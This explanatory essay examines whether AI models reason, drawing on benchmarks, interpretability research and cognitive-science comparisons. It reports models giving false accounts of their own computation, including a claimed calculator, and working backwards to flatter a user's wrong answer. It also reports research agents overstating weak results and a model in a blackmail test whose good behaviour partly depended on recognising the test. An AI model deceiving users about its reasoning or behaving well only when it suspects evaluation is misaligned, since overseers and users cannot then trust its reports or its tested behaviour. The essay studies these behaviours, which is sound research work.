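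Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test that counts failures as well as successes. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied hundreds of problems that are still open. Bloom, who maintains a website about them, chose 68 for their difficulty and interest. Each AI got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%).

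Solving two of the 68 problems is a low score, but the test was very hard. Bloom chose only problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them, and he estimates that AI had previously solved just three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. No proof of any of the 68 was known in August 2026, so Astra couldn't have learned its two solutions in training. A proof that only sounded convincing would have failed, because the software rejects any proof with an invalid step.

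Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions found outside the official test, without a common budget, so we can't compare it directly with Astra's two.

Choosing techniques that fit together to settle a new question is a form of reasoning, even if mathematicians already knew all the techniques. That may be the case for these proofs, as it is for most human ones. An AI working in Lean can also try a step and, if it fails, try another, as often as its budget allows. This makes it a little more like a chess program than a mathematician with a notebook. It reasons differently from the mathematician, but under our working definition both it and the chess program reason.

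### Research without an answer key

Few jobs have anything like Lean to check each step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without it, using AI agents, which are systems that can run programs and work through a long task by themselves. Each agent received the main question of an unpublished AI research paper and had six days to work on it, with $3,000 to spend on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

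They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

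The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of designing a better experiment.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the failure wasn't limited to one model. They haven't yet reported results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, and some of these weaknesses could shrink as quickly as the gap on ARC-AGI-3 did.

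### Which claims of pattern-matching survive?

Language models now do more than "pattern-matching", if that means finding a stored problem that resembles the new one and copying its solution. Such copying can't explain a valid proof of something nobody had proved, and it is a poor explanation of Astra's success at unfamiliar games. The weaker claim that changing a few names or numbers will make any model fail was already doubtful for GPT-4o in 2024.

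Pattern-matching can also mean recognising familiar kinds of steps and combining them. Language models may well do this, but so does a doctor who recognises low thyroid hormone as a possible cause of tiredness and then checks whether it fits the other symptoms. This kind of pattern-matching can be part of reasoning, so finding it in a model doesn't show that the model only imitates.

The remaining claim is that AI systems reason unreliably. Models up to at least o1 did better when the answer was a likely piece of text, some smaller models still lose a lot of accuracy when a problem's form changes, and much newer models follow misleading arguments. A model can therefore reason its way to one answer and fall back on a familiar pattern for the next. The man with the thyroid complaint can't use a proof the same model wrote last month to tell whether it reasoned about his case, particularly if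 his illness is unusual and nothing checks the chatbot's conclusion.

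## What do a model's internal computations show?

Language models sometimes reach an answer through intermediate steps that don't appear in their output. Researchers have altered those steps and seen the answer change to match, which rules out surface imitation in the cases they examined. But they can trace only part of what a model computes, and a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false.

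### How researchers test what a feature does

Interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its output. Developers can record every value a model computes while it answers a question, but it's hard to know what the values mean. A single neuron, one of the network's simple units, usually helps represent several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

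In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model to imitate much of Haiku's computation using 30 million features. A feature is an internal pattern that stands for something, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading passages of text that activate it. If the passages are all about Texas, they label the feature "Texas".

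The researchers then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. This gave them a hypothesis about Claude but not yet good evidence for it, because they had traced the influence through the replacement model. A feature can also be active without contributing to the answer, just as a car's brake lights come on when the driver brakes but don't slow the car.

To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features inside the original model, strengthened them or replaced them with others. If the answer changes as predicted, the feature probably helped cause the original answer. They chose their labels for the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

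### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Tracing the model's internal computations suggested that it did the second. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

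When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model named something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The question still mentioned only Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento".

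This result meets our working definition of reasoning, because the model combined two pieces of information, and changing the information at the intermediate step changed its answer. The result is also the kind of evidence that Block's argument requires, because it concerns how the model produced its answer.

But the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model seems to have recalled the answer and worked it out at the same time, so even for one short sentence we can't always say a model only recalled the answer or only worked it out.

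### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Although the model writes one word at a time, features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit," were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

These features influenced the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In one poem about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

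The model was choosing its next word partly to reach a word it hadn't written yet, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues' picture of a walk from one word to the next leaves out. It may not always plan like this, though. The researchers who investigated the poems found planned words in only about half of them, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method missed it.

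### Adding without carrying

A network can learn to add without memorising sums or carrying digits. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One gave a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's final digit, 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

Many people have also memorized that 6 and 9 make 15, but they don't usually combine this with a rough estimate of the total. So the model was calculating, though not by the method children learn at school.

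The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which is 1995 for volume 36. The model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A stored list of sums would not be enough for this, because the model first had to treat the reference as an addition problem.

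### Explanations that don't match the computation

The researchers asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced its answer again, they found the same two routes as before and no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded any internal method that gave the right numbers. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they do it, so its explanation, unlike its answer, was surface imitation.

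A chain of thought can be misleading in the same way. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed that it did calculate the square root of 64 on the way. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out without help, and it claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one.

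They then gave it the cosine problem again, adding that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so that its working would end at the user's answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed the cosine to fit. When they suggested wrong answers to the square root problem, the model sometimes hesitated but always ended with the right one.

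If the man with the thyroid complaint tells a chatbot what he suspects, the chatbot could likewise work backwards from his suggestion, and its explanation would look the same as if it had started from his symptoms.

These cosine problems were artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed a reasoning model's answer, the model often didn't mention the hint in its chain of thought. Leaving out a hint is less serious than falsely claiming to have used a calculator, since everything else in the explanation may be true. But someone reading the chain of thought to learn why the model gave its answer would still miss the real reason.

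### People also invent reasons

Healthy people commonly give sincere-sounding but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their behaviour, so they give whatever reason seems plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose that pair for its quality, not its position.

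Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, draw a parallel between choice blindness and the model's false account of how it does addition. In choice blindness experiments, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Many don't notice, and explain why they preferred a face they had rejected.

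So the doctor may not know why she suspected a thyroid problem either. She may have recognised the pattern at once and then explained her suspicion with the textbook account of what thyroid hormone does. If the man trusts her over the chatbot because she can say how she reached her diagnosis, he probably overestimates how well she can do this.

But people and models confabulate somewhat differently. Dehaene and Naccache note that people can genuinely introspect, though mostly about slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who has just carried a 1 can usually say so, whereas the model's explanation included carrying even though its computation didn't. A model's explanations also come from descriptions of human thinking, so they are likely to sound human even when its method isn't. The reason a person invents is at least one that often motivates people, but a model's explanation may describe a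 process the model never uses.

### What models can report about themselves

Some of models' statements about themselves do depend on their internal state. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's default seems to be that it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress this default. If the model says that it doesn't know who someone is, this may be because no such feature has suppressed the default. This is evidence against the claim that a language model has no internal signal of what it knows, though the signal can be wrong.

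In 2025, Anthropic also began testing whether models can detect changes to their own internal states. Researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's computation, told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and asked whether it noticed anything. The best models sometimes named the right concept but often failed.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adapted this test for newer models. When they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, its reply named lightning as the thought it had detected. The reply didn't mention lightning before that point, so the pattern hadn't made the model produce the word at every opportunity.

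The researchers then switched off the 1% of the model's attention heads that were best at passing on this kind of information. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information from one place in the text to another. The rate at which the model named the inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce this rate. The model's reports therefore depended on information about its internal state reaching the part of the text where it answered.

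This is a narrow kind of self-knowledge, because a model that can name a thought may still be unable to identify whether someone inserted it. When the researchers inserted no thought but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely answer was "elephant". That answer wasn't completely arbitrary, because "elephant" already appeared in the model's internal activity as it read the question.

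### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues propose that only a small part of what a model represents is in a form it can put into words, which would explain why a model can report "lightning" but not how it adds. They looked for this part mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a long list of numbers, *h*, for each piece of text. The researchers measured how a small change to *h* at a given layer would affect the list at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

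*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates the final list that would result if the model put its current state into words. The model's usual procedure for choosing words then turns this estimate into ranked words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for *J*.

Averaging across texts matters because, in a single text, a pattern might make the model output "eight" for many reasons. A pattern that tends to make it output "spider" across a thousand different texts is more likely to represent spiders.

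The lens showed computations that never appeared in the model's answers. In one test, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

They then swapped one such pattern for another, leaving the rest of the model's state alone. The table shows some of the results.

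| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many legs the animal that spins webs has | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish for French | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |

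A larger test used 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the unspoken middle step for another produced the answer that matched the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In the last row of the table, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, though it now said the passage was in French. It must have had other information about the language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions. Similarly, whatever produced Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation may not have had access to its addition routes, though nobody has tested this directly.

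The patterns the lens detects account for no more than about 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but some tasks depend heavily on them. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a review was positive. But in the most severe version of this test, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

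The model's performance on school arithmetic fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was using the page to store results it would otherwise have had to hold internally. If they are right, a chain of thought can be part of the real calculation, even though it sometimes misdescribes that calculation. A chain of thought is probably more informative when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down.

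### Noticing a test without saying so

A model's unspoken thoughts can also affect how we should interpret its good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model never tried to blackmail him in 180 trials. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, and in 71% of trials the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

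When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model wrote this in only 3% of attempts, and it tried blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the other 167, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though not the only one. A developer who had seen only the original 180 refusals would have been too confident about what the model would do if it treated the situation as real.

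### The comparison with the human mind

Gurnee and colleagues named their finding after global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, outside our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. For example, a driver can change gear without thinking while she plans dinner. The plan is in her workspace, so she can describe it, revise it or combine it with the fact that the shops close at six.

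The patterns that the lens detects have several of the same properties. The model can report them, keep them active when asked, and use them for many purposes. For example, replacing the pattern for France with the one for China could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, which also included months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the answer that matched the new pattern, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

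The workspace also has limited capacity. About 25 word-patterns can be active at once, but many belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. Most estimates for human working memory are three or four items, according to Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory.

Models also differ from brains in large ways. The brain sustains a thought with loops of activity, whereas a model's layers run once, in order, for each piece of text. To think for longer, the model has to write text and read it back. It can also look up its earlier internal states exactly, while a person's memory starts to fade within moments. The model's workspace seems to consist mostly of words, while people can also hold in mind a face or a movement they couldn't describe. This apparent difference may arise partly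 because the lens can detect only words.

Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace. They therefore think a machine could be conscious, and that Claude has many of the ingredients. But they advise caution about calling Claude conscious, since it has no body and keeps no lasting memory of a conversation. As developers of the workspace theory, they have an interest in its success.

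Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything. They point out that some theories tie consciousness to the brain's biology or physical structure, and experiments on computation can't test those theories. One could even conclude that a system can have a workspace and feel nothing, which would mean global workspace theory is wrong.

The model's own descriptions of its experience don't settle the question either. Suppressing part of the workspace made Claude describe itself in more mechanical language, as we might expect if it had been reporting real experiences. But it did the same to Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences, including those of someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The workspace seems to help the model write about experience in general.

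The comparison has more limited relevance to the man's claim that his doctor thinks as he does and the chatbot doesn't. It suggests that a model and a person can be alike at Marr's second level, in how they organise information, with a small part available for deliberate reasoning and a much larger part processed automatically. But two minds could both have a workspace and still put different concepts in it, want different things and make different mistakes.

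### How much researchers can see

The evidence has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly the successes. The computations that researchers can read may be simpler, or more like human thinking, than those they can't.

The replacement model is also only an approximation that leaves some of the original model's activity unexplained, and the method doesn't show why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. So the researchers could see that Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine problem, but not why it used that answer.

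The Jacobian lens is simpler to use, but it can only identify concepts that the model writes as a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It also doesn't show how the concepts are related. If it showed "thyroid", "low" and "slow" while a chatbot read the man's symptoms, we couldn't tell whether the chatbot had concluded that too little thyroid hormone slows the body down or had only associated the words.

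Anthropic did most of this research, on its own models. But Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the workspace findings on an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that includes Dehaene and Naccache's essay.

A few clear cases, such as the swap of Texas for California, are enough to refute the claim that language models never do more than surface imitation. But they can't show how often models go beyond such imitation, or whether they do so on harder problems.

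The man can also learn little from them about his own diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's computations in a medical case, where it had to suggest a useful follow-up question about a patient. They present this as a proof of concept, because the patient had textbook symptoms and one obvious likely illness. An underactive thyroid with the usual symptoms might be a similar case, but an unusual illness wouldn't be.

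## How closely do AI systems match human cognition?

Language models make many of the same choices as people and some of the same mistakes, and their internal activity can help predict a person's brain activity. But similar results can come from different processes, and models trained to reason are in some ways less like people than earlier ones. Models also learn from far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

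### Predicting what people choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments. The transcripts contain over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

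In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts they don't know. Suppose the left machine has paid about 60 points on each of four tries, and the right one paid 50 on its only try. Some people will stay with the left machine, while others will try the right one again to learn more. Given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

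The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, as in ordinary text prediction, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Centaur's average penalty for people it hadn't seen in training was 0.44, the same as if it had given every actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The table converts the other published penalties the same way. Psychologists built the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

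| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None |

In the second test, the players flew on magic carpets instead of travelling to distant planets by spaceship, as they had in training. The third test used three slot machines, a number that never appeared in training. The specialised model did badly there partly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a game with two machines.

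The logic problems were the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues had kept all logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur scored 19%, which was better than Llama but not impressive. The problems came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers to each question. If participants also had five options, assigning each an equal probability would have scored 20%.

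Centaur can also play the games itself. In one slot machine game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it was about as willing to try a machine whose payout was uncertain. In another test, it predicted how people and artificial players would act in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% about artificial players. People in the original experiment were also better at predicting other people than artificial players.

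### Does predicting people explain them?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes Binz and colleagues' description of Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, and can't lead to such a theory because it doesn't propose any mechanism of thought. Similarly, a receptionist who has typed a doctor's prescriptions for twenty years might guess most of them correctly without knowing any medicine. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms, and argues that researchers should closely examine what a model like Centaur was trained on before interpreting its results.

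The critics are right that the predictions don't reveal the process. As the example of 36 + 59 showed, a model can get the same total as a schoolchild without carrying the 1.

Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They describe prediction as a first step and turning Centaur into a theory as the next. They also showed how Centaur could help psychologists find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break a tie.

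This rule predicted people's choices better than the original researchers' theories did, but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings because a better expert liked it. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of ratings and the quality of the experts. The new rule predicted choices about as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

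So psychologists can use a model that explains nothing by itself to find where their explanations fail. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes this as a way to build more accurate explanatory models. But Centaur may not be necessary for this. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes psychological theories as short programs, has matched or beaten Centaur without any training on human choices.

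### When logic conflicts with belief

Mistakes can be more revealing than correct answers, because a problem often has only one right answer but many wrong ones. For example, many people accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays." The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", the logic stays the same, but far fewer people accept the conclusion, an effect psychologists call belief bias.

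In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new problems of this kind to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was already believable. The models also tended to be less confident about arguments that people took longer to judge.

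People and the larger models differed on a harder puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that must be turned over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. The larger models were right more often than people, and when they were wrong, they chose F, which the rule doesn't mention, more often than people did. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers scored the models' answers.

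Yet both people and models did better when the same puzzle was about something realistic, such as checking whether anyone under 21 is drinking beer. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for such parallels. Models may have copied human mistakes from text written by people, or people and models may have separately learned from a similar world that believable conclusions are usually true, so that judging a conclusion by its believability is a useful shortcut. Only the first would be imitation, and the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

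### Newer models make fewer of these mistakes

Some later models show almost no belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 100% of the arguments in which logic and belief agreed and 99.2% of those in which they conflicted. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% and 35.2%.

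That large gap may have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions containing made-up words as unbelievable, which left only 38 believable ones. By our calculation from their published totals, a program that called every argument invalid would score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. This 52-point gap would look like belief bias, even though the program has no beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so it behaved much like this program. The near-perfect scores of the best models don't have this problem.

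In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) found similar progress on 5,000 valid Japanese arguments with hard-to-believe conclusions. GPT-4o accepted 79.5% of them, and the newer GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7%. The smaller GPT-5-nano accepted 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting but only 69.2% at its lowest, so extra reasoning seems to help. But because every argument was valid, a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

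If models had only copied people's reasoning, we would expect them to keep making such a common human mistake. Some models now follow logic even where people would find it absurd. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared textbook logic with ordinary judgement on 200 problems. For example, does the fact that 2 + 2 isn't 5 imply that if 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside? In textbook logic it does, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Hardly anyone would accept this in conversation, but the reasoning models almost always did.

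People also sometimes draw conclusions from ordinary speech that textbook logic doesn't allow. If a doctor says, "You may take ibuprofen or paracetamol," her patient will conclude that he may take ibuprofen. The reasoning models did better on this kind of problem than on the blue car problem. Telling them to use common sense helped only partly.

Ozeki and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same original network. When asked to think step by step, the chat models were often closer to everyday judgement. This suggests that later training, and not just the network's design, made the reasoning models less humanlike. However, the researchers relied on people trained in logic to decide what counted as everyday judgement, rather than surveying the public, and they tested only open-weight models.

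AI systems still show other human weaknesses. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an earlier belief despite contrary evidence, in nearly every model it tested. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the time that new evidence weakened its conclusion, but revised its answer correctly only 20% of the time. Another model, Qwen3-32B, showed less bias when it had time to think. If a patient mentions a normal blood test halfway through a conversation, for example, a chatbot might agree that the result matters but still keep its first diagnosis.

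### The same verdict for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked at whether language models and human raters can agree on a news website's reliability but disagree about what matters in judging it. They asked six models whether each of 2,286 sites was reliable and compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites by written standards.

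The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. They were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

The researchers then asked 50 non-experts in Rome to choose five of six criteria and rank them before rating Italian news sites. AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. Nearly all the people and agents put factual accuracy first. The agents usually placed openness about a site's ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

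The agents and the people often reached different verdicts too. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. But the people's ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, though they did poorly on the ones it considered reliable.

Loru and colleagues, who include Quattrociocchi, see this as epistemia and conclude that the models rely on associations between words. One of their reasons is that models did fairly well when given only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 from the homepage. But someone who knows the BBC's reputation could also rate its website from the address, and that wouldn't mean she couldn't judge an article.

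The difference in criteria is also hard to interpret. Professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, so the agents may have resembled experts more than they resembled the volunteers. The rankings show only what people and agents said mattered to them, and the invented explanations of arithmetic and stockings showed that neither models nor people always describe correctly how they reached an answer.

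### Comparing a model with a brain

Researchers can also look for resemblance inside the model. A common method is to test whether its internal numbers predict a person's brain activity. Binz and colleagues did this using brain scans of 94 people who had played the game with the carpets or an abstract version of it. They recorded Centaur's internal numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, as it read what each player had done. For each region of each player's brain, they then looked for the weights that made this sum match the region's activity as closely as possible:

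predicted activity = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

They chose the weights using two parts of the scan and tested them on a third part. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Centaur scored higher than Llama, even though its extra training used only people's choices, not brain scans.

A model can score well on this test without working as the brain does. Suppose part of a child's brain becomes more active as the sum she is working out gets larger. The number on a calculator's display would then predict this activity, though the calculator adds with binary circuits. Similarly, a player's brain and Centaur both have to register whether the player has just won treasure. We would expect their activity to be correlated for that reason alone, even if they used the information in completely different ways.

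The method also favours systems with many internal numbers, because at least one of those numbers is more likely to rise and fall with the brain's activity. This may partly explain why a specialised psychological model, which has far fewer, scored much lower than Centaur. Testing the weights on new data guards against chance matches, but a match with the wrong cause would still pass.

A second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation with the brain data was on average only 0.007 higher than Llama's, with an error range that almost included zero. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that the extra training hadn't worsened the model's match with the brain, and it hadn't.

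Swapping one pattern for another, as researchers did with Texas and California, would be a better test, but nobody can do this with a person's thoughts. If they could, and the same swap changed the person's answer in the same way, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Pictures that fool only the machine

Another way to compare concepts is to ask which of three objects is the odd one out. Given a panda, a gibbon and a bicycle, a person and an AI would probably both choose the bicycle. Researchers can use thousands of such answers from each to map how similar the person and the AI judge any two objects to be. But even if the two maps matched, the person and the AI might recognise a panda by different features.

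Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, can expose such a difference, since a person may see no change. In a famous 2014 case, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google made an invisible change to a photograph of a panda. An image-recognition network that had labelled the original correctly then labelled the altered version a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

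The trick works because many tiny changes can add up. Imagine a simple program that multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in a photograph by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "panda". The weights average 0.01 in size, and some are negative. If we change every number by just 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always in the direction that lowers the score, the total drop is 150,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 6. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the photograph shows a panda, this would cut the program's estimated probability from 95% to about 5%. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they are vulnerable for much the same reason.

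A person calls the animal a panda because of its round ears and black eye patches, which the change doesn't affect. The network must have relied at least partly on something else. It may have used a real pattern, invisible to people, that helps distinguish pandas from gibbons in most photographs. If so, the network could sort pictures usefully without having our concept of a panda.

That network was much simpler than today's AI systems, so the example shows only that a machine can label ordinary pictures as people do without seeing them the same way. Something similar can happen with text, as when a longer prompt made a chatbot fail the car wash question.

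### What children and models learn from

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 73 million by her tenth birthday. Meta reported training Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the child would need about 1.5 million years to hear that much. She would need 26 years to hear even the Psych-101 transcripts, which Centaur's training went through once.

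Counting words leaves out most of a child's experience, though. She also sees, hears and touches things, and she starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. So she learns from much less language than a model does, but not necessarily from less information.

A child also learns language by using it. If she asks for more juice and sees that nobody has understood, she can try another word. Lampinen and colleagues point out that models mostly receive language passively, while people use it to deal with each other, and that models have no direct experience of the situations the words describe. They suggest that this may account for some of the differences between human and model reasoning. Models that practise on mathematics or programming do get to try things and see whether they work, but having a proof checked is very different from talking with a parent.

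A useful experiment, similar to ones Lampinen and colleagues propose, would be to train a model on about as much language as a person hears and see whether it still shows belief bias. If it did, models wouldn't need trillions of words to acquire the bias, and the explanation for it in models might also apply to people.

### Are the parallels deep?

Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, argue that human and artificial minds are "very much alike". Drawing on 363 articles, they conclude that both work mainly by statistics, association and approximation, have biases and distorted memories, and make decisions that are hard to explain. They say that critics who dismiss AI as pattern-matching compare it with an ideal of reasoning that no human has ever met. They concede that people, unlike AI, have bodies, intentions and experiences.

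They are right about the ideal reasoner, but research on belief bias suggests that even the thyroid patient's doctor will sometimes accept a bad argument for a diagnosis she already believes.

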